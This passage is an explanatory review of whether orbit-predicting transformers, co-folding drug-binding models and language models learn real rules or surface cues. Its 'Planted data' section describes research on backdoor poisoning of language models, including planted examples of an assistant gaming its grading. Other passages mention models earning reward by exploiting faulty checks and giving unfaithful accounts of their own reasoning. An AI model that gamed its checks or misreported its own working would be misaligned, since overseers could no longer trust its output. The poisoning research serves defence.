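Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict gravitational force. They first trained it on 1% of the true forces on the solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated star-planet pairs and took five samples of its predictions. To each sample they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance.

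As a check, the researchers gave the true states to a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the labels contained enough information to recover the law. But the comparison favours the simple method, because it received the masses and velocities directly, while the network had to infer them from positions.

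This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not apply Newton's law. There is weaker evidence that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search on erratic predictions can return a different formula each time. The experiment also shows that the network failed in use, but only at the new task of predicting forces. It still predicted orbits very accurately.

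### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged, training only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict the force. They compared this with other ways of getting the force on 50 test sets outside the training range.

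| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout from the planets' raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning had weakened the internal signals for speed and distance but not those for mass. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This criticism fits the solar-system test, since all eight planets orbit the Sun. It fits the five formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing that test's star masses from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's.

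Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, the networks forecast badly, and the best readout correlated at only about 0.2 with the true energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, probably because the network learned the task from the new labels.

A readout can show that the network's internal values contain the force, but not that the network uses the force to predict orbits. This readout was also off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to it was 1/r² plus an unexplained term, which falls well short of Newton's law.

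So the probe is a reasonable test of what happens when someone adapts a network to a new task with few labels, as people often do, but it doesn't reliably show what the network contained beforehand.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how Vafa and colleagues had trained the network. The original network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly (the best linear readout of a bin's numbers explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinate), but calculating a force requires accurate distances.

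Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. They added noise to the inputs during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and tested how well a linear readout could extract the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
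|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. If **r** is the position, Δt the time between observations and **a** the acceleration due to gravity, then for short intervals

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line for another 0.2 time units would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions needs to calculate something equivalent to this pull, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it.

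Training choices can therefore lead a transformer to a Newtonian representation, at least in a simple case like this one, where every star had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in the original data, two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, so the same remedy would need at least three.

The network with the longer history was less Newtonian but predicted future positions more accurately, because noise affects a curve fitted to many points less than it affects a step-by-step calculation. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model could handle situations radically different from its training data.

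Another approach is to build more of the physics into the network. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) describes a network that represents each body and the force between each pair. This design makes it possible to recover Newton's law, but the designers have already supplied much of the answer.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested milder additions in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. In one version, they recorded each planet's position relative to its star and trained the network to predict how its own internal values would change as the planet moved. After fine-tuning, the agreement between predicted and true force directions (1 is perfect) was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. This result comes from a single training run.

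In another version, the network also learned to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, this reduced the mean squared error of its position forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. Adding a component that represents the geometry between bodies cut the forecast error from 0.20 to 0.06, but the predicted orbits drifted further from constant angular momentum.

Christou and colleagues found a clearer benefit from physics when they used it to generate the forecast. Two networks received the same two images of a damped pendulum and predicted the next 20 seconds. One repeatedly predicted visual features. The other estimated the pendulum's angle and speed, then calculated its later motion with mechanical equations that were partly fixed and partly learned. The typical error in the angle was 1.13 radians for the first network and 0.04 for the second. When the rod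 was longer than in training, the second network's error in acceleration rose nearly sevenfold but was still less than a third of the first network's.

### How co-folding models predict drug binding

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 take the protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called a ligand, and predict the positions of the atoms in both. They learn from structures scientists have determined by experiment. Most also search databases for related proteins to use as additional input.

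Physics-based docking programs such as AutoDock Vina start from a known protein structure. They try many positions for the ligand and score each one using approximate forces between atoms.

On ordinary cases, AlphaFold 3 is much more accurate. The table gives success rates on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, from *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) and *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

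| Method | Pocket given | Pocket not given |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 93.2% | 80.5% |
| AutoDock Vina | about 60% | – |
| DiffDock, an earlier learned method | – | 38% |

### Pockets in which nothing should bind

Masters and colleagues tested whether such accuracy depends on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help to hold it. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids in closest contact with ATP in three ways:

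- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so the pocket is full.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They then gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To check what should happen, they also ran detailed physical simulations of ATP moving in and out of the pocket.

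| Pocket | Share of time bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All close to the measured position |
| Glycine | 42% | All in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two entirely in the pocket, two shifted but still drawn to it |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All still in the pocket |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation suggests that ATP can still bind there. The other two results are much stronger evidence against them. Several of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

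This is the reverse of an adversarial example, because a change that should matter leaves the answer almost the same. A likely reason is that CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so the altered versions are still 96% identical to the original. Masters and colleagues point out that a database search will probably return the same related proteins. The rest of the protein then acts much like a hospital marker on an X-ray, identifying a family in which ATP usually sits in that pocket.

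The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a structure that none of the models had trained on, the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models still placed the inhibitor in nearly the same position after every change. The fourth had failed even with the unaltered protein.

AlphaFold 3 responded to some changes, but on a standard set of 285 complexes, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after the proteins were altered. Where its confidence score was above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% remained in that position in the altered ones. A high confidence score therefore did little to rule out this error. The researchers did not simulate all 285 complexes, so some of those ligands might really have stayed bound,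 especially in the glycine versions.

Changing the ligand gave mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its protein. In their simulations, glucose was bound 91% of the time with no added groups, 81% with one, 6% with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out of the pocket as groups were added, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group. The researchers treat this as the expected response, but their simulations suggest it was too early.

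When ATP's negatively charged end was replaced with one to three positive charges, the molecule never stayed in its original position in simulations. With one added charge, all four models still placed it there. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out, and the other two hardly moved it.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the models do not reliably apply the physics of binding. They are less direct evidence that the models fail in practice, since drug developers rarely replace 11 amino acids at once. But mutations in a binding pocket can stop a drug from working, and a model that misses the effect of 11 changes is unlikely to reliably predict the effect of one.

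The models also place the ligand somewhere in every prediction, even if it would not bind. Docking has a similar limitation, because the user usually restricts the search to a chosen region. Masters and colleagues did not run a docking program on the altered pockets, so their tests do not show that docking would have done better.

### Targets unlike the training data

Tests on real complexes that differ from those in the training data give stronger evidence that these models fail in use. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, published in 2026, found that the accuracy of current co-folding models depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data, on every measure of success used. Sometimes a model never generated the correct position, and sometimes it did but ranked a wrong one higher. The study concludes that current models still need much improvement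 on unfamiliar complexes, and that a shortage of varied training data is a major reason.

AlphaFold 3's lead over AutoDock Vina on PoseBusters may therefore be smaller for a new kind of target, since its 93% is an average over familiar and unfamiliar complexes. Vina's scoring does not depend in the same way on having seen a similar complex, but its 60% is also an average, so the two figures do not show which method would do better on a new target.

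Poor results on past data do not always carry over to practical use either. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier research on AlphaFold 2, which predicts the protein without a ligand. In tests on known complexes, docking into its predicted structures gave less accurate ligand positions than docking into experimental ones. But when researchers searched for new ligands, they found similar numbers, of similar quality, with either kind of structure. In those searches, the learned model supplied the protein's shape, and a physics-inspired scoring function ranked the candidate ligands.

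## Language models: surface cues, planted data and signs of understanding

An orbit network predicts positions, and a co-folding model predicts where atoms are. A large language model predicts text, which can be about either of those or anything else, so it is harder to say what the model would have to learn to predict well.

### From likely words to checked answers

Training starts with a huge collection of text. At each point in it, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual next word more probable. For a text of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

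$$-\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

This is empirical risk minimisation again, and by itself it produces a purely statistical predictor. Suppose that 80% of the pages containing "17 × 24 =" continue with 408, which is right, and 20% with 398. The model with the lowest loss gives 398 a probability of 20%. But most multiplication problems that could appear in a text have never been written down, so a model that had learned to multiply would predict the answers better than one that had only counted pages.

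Developers then train the model further. One widely used method gives it problems with answers that software can check, such as sums, programs and formal proofs. The model writes many attempts y at a problem x, and training makes the successful ones more likely:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

R is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Any probability the model still gives to 398 lowers its expected reward, however many web pages contain that answer. But the check usually covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel gets the same reward as a correct calculation. A model can also earn reward by exploiting a fault in the check.

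"Purely statistical" describes the first stage of training fairly well but the finished system poorly. After the second stage, the model is no longer fitted to reproduce the relation between inputs and outcomes in a dataset. It can write out a chain of reasoning, run a program or submit a proof to a checker, so some of its answers come with an explicit account that people can examine. The underlying network is still a fitted formula with no stated account of its subject, and it can retain cues from the training text.

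### Two early findings

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually followed from it. The researchers wrote pairs in which it didn't, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored well on the standard test but did far worse than guessing on these pairs.

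*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has since automated the search for such cues. The software proposes patterns, keeps those that correlate with a label in the data, and then edits each pattern out of a sentence while preserving the sentence's meaning. If the classifier's answer shifts, the classifier was using the pattern. BERT used 9 of 10 candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model with better training, used only 6. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction, which BERT used, even though both had learned from the same data. In classifiers of film reviews, the software found no pattern in use. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not show that the classifier uses one.

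The other finding concerned school arithmetic. In 2024 researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems made from an existing test by changing the names and numbers. They also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on one day and 58 on the next, and five of them are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total, but many models subtracted the five. The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, had extra training in reasoning, and its accuracy fell much less, from about 95% to 77%.

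Neither problem looks like a general limit on newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. A model that regularly confused who paid whom, or used every number in a problem whether or not it was relevant, could not have done that. However, a high score on carefully worded problems is only indirect evidence of how a model handles badly worded ones.

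### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

A subtler cue is the grammatical pattern of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where is Paris located?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the pattern and the name.

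To test this, they further trained three sizes of an open model, OLMo 2, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as a city and its country. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on each kind of fact, using both its usual pattern and one borrowed from another kind. The table shows the share of correct completions by the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

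| Wording | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, which break the meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the right kind | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model had clearly tied the facts to the sentence pattern, since borrowed patterns with much the same meaning cut its accuracy by more than half. It also gave the trained answer just as often when antonyms reversed the meaning. But it nearly always failed to give that answer when random words were used, so the pattern was not enough by itself, and the "Paris clouded" example is more dramatic than the typical result. The correlation in the training data was perfect by design, and ordinary text is unlikely to be so regular.

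The evidence on models as people use them is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying tweets as positive or negative fell from 69% to 36% when the patterns changed from familiar to unfamiliar (with synonyms in both), and GPT-4o mini's fell from 100% to 44%. Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. Shaib and colleagues say they don't know whether these models were trained on the collection the patterns came from.

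The method also has a problem. The researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar if not. A model that fails on one wording will probably also fail on a version with synonyms, so some drop would appear even without any link between structure and subject. The researchers also report that the same reliance can make models decline harmful requests less consistently. They did not test reasoning models, and all the leading models are now reasoning models.

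### Medical questions without the picture

According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so it matters whether high scores on medical tests reflect medical reasoning. In 2025 researchers stress-tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions that came with medical images.

Removing the image sometimes made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the journal JAMA fell from 86.6% to 82.9%. Clinicians who reviewed the questions judged that the text was usually enough to answer them, so the high score without images is not a fault in the model. The researchers therefore also selected questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that should be impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

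| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, all four wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o scored so low without images because it usually declined to answer, which is what a careful doctor would do. The other four models scored well above chance on questions they should not have been able to answer. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones, which suggests much of it came from clues in the original options.

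Changing the order of the options had a smaller effect. GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without images and rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them. Judging by the percentages, the set had about 175 questions, so differences this small could be partly chance.

In another test, the researchers replaced the image with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The researchers attribute this to learned associations between questions and answers, which probably explain part of the drop. But the patient's history still described the original case, and a doctor might also hesitate if the history and the scan pointed to different diseases. The researchers did not report doctors' accuracy on the altered questions.

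The models' written explanations were a poor guide to how they had reached an answer. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. When a model misread an image, its further reasoning often built on the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly did not help, and on two of the image tests it lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

All five models have been superseded, and newer ones score much higher on medical exams. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.3% of questions correctly on the first German licensing exam and 98.4% on the second. In the study described in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two products made for doctors on all three tests, including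 one with 100 real questions from physicians.

These results only partly answer the objection, because they are ordinary scores and the earlier models had good ordinary scores too. The German study has one relevant comparison, in which questions with images lowered everybody's scores, but the models' more than the students'. However, a model that gets 98% or 99% right overall can't have lost very much on images unless few questions had them.

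More recent stress tests still find problems. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes software that altered medical questions by adding distracting stories, misleading suggestions or physiologically impossible details, and every model tested became less reliable. Its strongest model on open-ended cases was o3, so the same objection applies. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports a test of 16 models. The test changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, where 1 presumably means full consistency, and no model exceeded 0.5.

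That last test measures consistency, and a more consistent model would not necessarily be more accurate. Half of the 100 questions were about the patient's future healthcare costs, and American hospitals have spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. A model whose cost estimates change with race may therefore be accurate but still be a bad basis for deciding who gets care, as the care-management algorithm was. For the questions about risk of death, sex can also be medically relevant.

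The 2025 percentages probably understate what current models can do, but nobody can tell from exam scores whether these models still guess from the answer options. To find out, researchers would have to test them on questions altered in the same way and have doctors answer those questions for comparison.

### Planted data

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, so someone could plant documents to change how a model behaves. The planted material typically links a trigger, such as a rare phrase, to an unwanted behaviour. This fault, called a backdoor, is hard to find by ordinary testing because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

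*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The same 250 documents worked even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models safer.

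For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had used 0.1%, which for these models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The share probably matters so little because the trigger appears nowhere else. Clean text doesn't contradict the planted association, so adding more clean text does little to remove it.

The result came from models much smaller than today's leading ones, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples was the main factor when they trained existing chat models further. They did not examine whether any product in use has a backdoor, and developers filter their data and train models extensively after the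 first stage. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a model's size alone does not protect it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make planted data take effect. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German continued 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, still answered in English. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

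They found the same pattern in quite different tasks.

| Planted material | Unwanted behaviour | Planted data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

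The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the third is for a simple digit classifier. Longer training doesn't explain the German result, since training on the planted lists alone for as many steps had no effect. In another experiment, the planted examples showed an assistant gaming its grading, under a prompt that asked it to. With clean examples added, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

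Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the planted lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the data do not reveal which of them goes with German. Training takes the easier option and attributes German to the task, which never comes up in conversation. The clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves only the name. If there are n_p planted examples and n_c clean ones of the same kind, the share of the behaviour that carries over to conversation is

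$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples gives 1/1.315, or 76%. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the effect, so the closeness of 76% to 72% is not a test of the theory. The formula also does not explain why a very large amount of planted data sometimes worked without any clean data.

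Invariant risk minimisation uses the same kind of contrast to find reliable features, whereas here it helps the model to learn the planted trigger.

A developer who tests each batch of data separately may find nothing wrong with a batch that becomes harmful when combined with others. No one knows how often this could happen in a leading model. The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers had constructed, and covered later training, not the first stage. Like the work by Souly and colleagues, they identify a possible weakness but do not show that deployed models have it.

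### Proofs and unfamiliar games

The best evidence that language models do more than follow surface cues comes from mathematics. In October and November 2026, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In December, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. On the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

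Nobody had solved these problems, so the proofs could not have been in the training data. Proofs are also a demanding test, because one false step makes a proof invalid. Several of these proofs, including the one for VP ≠ VNP, came with a version that the proof checker Lean had verified line by line. An accidental correlation might lead a model to a promising idea, but Lean would still reject a false step. The LessWrong analysis found no support for the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might take more searching than understanding. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

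Unlike a diagnosis score, a proof explains why its conclusion must hold. But mathematics is unusually well suited to training on checked answers, because it has exact rules and a check that cannot be gamed. A model's success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how it would perform in medicine, where the right answer may take years to emerge.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing learning in a new situation. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

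In Pearl's terms, these games require intervention, because a player cannot learn what a button does by watching alone. Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise, and the gap between 70.3% and 100% indicates how much the surrounding software matters. Even so, a model that only matched new inputs to old answers would do badly on games whose rules it had never encountered.

### Looking for a model of the world inside the network

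Researchers have also looked inside networks for representations of the situation a text describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of Othello moves and found that its internal values encoded the positions of the discs. When they altered those values to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves, which decoding the disc positions alone could not have shown. Later work using inductive bias probes found that such networks represent the board only incompletely.

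In 2025 researchers at Anthropic did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model produced "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the replacement would not have changed its answer in that way.

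The same research showed that a model's account of its own working can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the total along one path, worked out the last digit along another and combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Its actual method worked, but its explanation came from the training text, much as the medical models described features that were not in their images.

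These experiments show that some language models contain usable representations of boards, places and quantities. The experiments cover narrow tasks in older and smaller models, and they do not show that every answer draws on such a representation.

### Why high ability and exploitable cues can coexist

A network can contain both a sound method and a shortcut for the same question. Suppose the wording of the answer options leads to the same answer as the image in 98% of training questions. Only the other 2% train the network to favor the image, so if the wording is quicker to use, the shortcut will survive for a long time. Learning better methods on other questions doesn't remove it. The Go program KataGo, for example, calculates ordinary fights better than any person but still misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, which rarely came up in its training.

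The way people measure ability and weakness also matters. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. With 500 independent attempts and a checker to discard the failures, the chance of at least one proof is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Now suppose that a second model answers 99% of reworded medical questions correctly. Someone who tries 500 rewordings in search of an error has the same 99.3% chance of finding one. The first model looks brilliant and the second looks brittle, but either impression can come from a single result in 500. Whether the success rate per attempt or the chance of finding one such result matters more depends on the use. A mathematician can wait for one good attempt, while a patient usually gets a single answer and has no way to check it.

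This argument is limited because stress tests that report only the worst case do not distinguish a fault that appears once in 500 careful rewordings from one that appears whenever a picture is missing. The first is much less worrying. Failure reports are most useful when they include how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks developers should build a different kind of system. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions about it, without goals of its own and without acting in the world. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, weighting each theory T by how probable the data D make it:

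$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose every training picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One theory is that the label depends on the animal's shape, and another is that it depends on the landscape. Both fit the data perfectly, so each might get a weight of one half. For a picture of a cow on a beach, the first theory gives "cow" a probability of 99% and the second gives it 1%, so the weighted average is 50%. An ordinary classifier that had learned to rely on the landscape would confidently answer "camel". The Scientist AI would also fail to identify the animal, but its uncertainty would be a warning, and the disagreement between the theories would suggest which picture to collect next.

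Bengio's main reason is safety. A system trained to imitate people and win their approval may learn to deceive them or protect itself, and Bengio argues that one built only to explain would have no motive to do either. Such a system is meant to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not necessarily that it is true. It could help with research and also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

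Critics doubt that such a system could compete. The writer Gwern Branwen argued as early as 2016 that AIs that act will beat those that only answer questions, partly because acting lets them gather the information they need. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a small example of this. Somebody could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Its predictions could still affect the world, since people act on them, as they do on a bank's estimate of who will default.

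There are far too many possible theories to sum over, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the sum. That network could also learn shortcuts. For example, it might miss the shape theory because the landscape theory was easier to find, and it would then be as overconfident as the classifier it was meant to improve on. Some theories also make identical predictions about everything observed so far, so choosing between them requires an experiment or prior knowledge.

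Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The original paper is a research plan and does not report a working system, so the proposal's advantages have not been demonstrated. The language models have produced proofs without the separation between theories and answers, which weakens the case that explanatory ability requires the new design. The proofs have little bearing on Bengio's main concern, which is what a very capable system might do with its ability.
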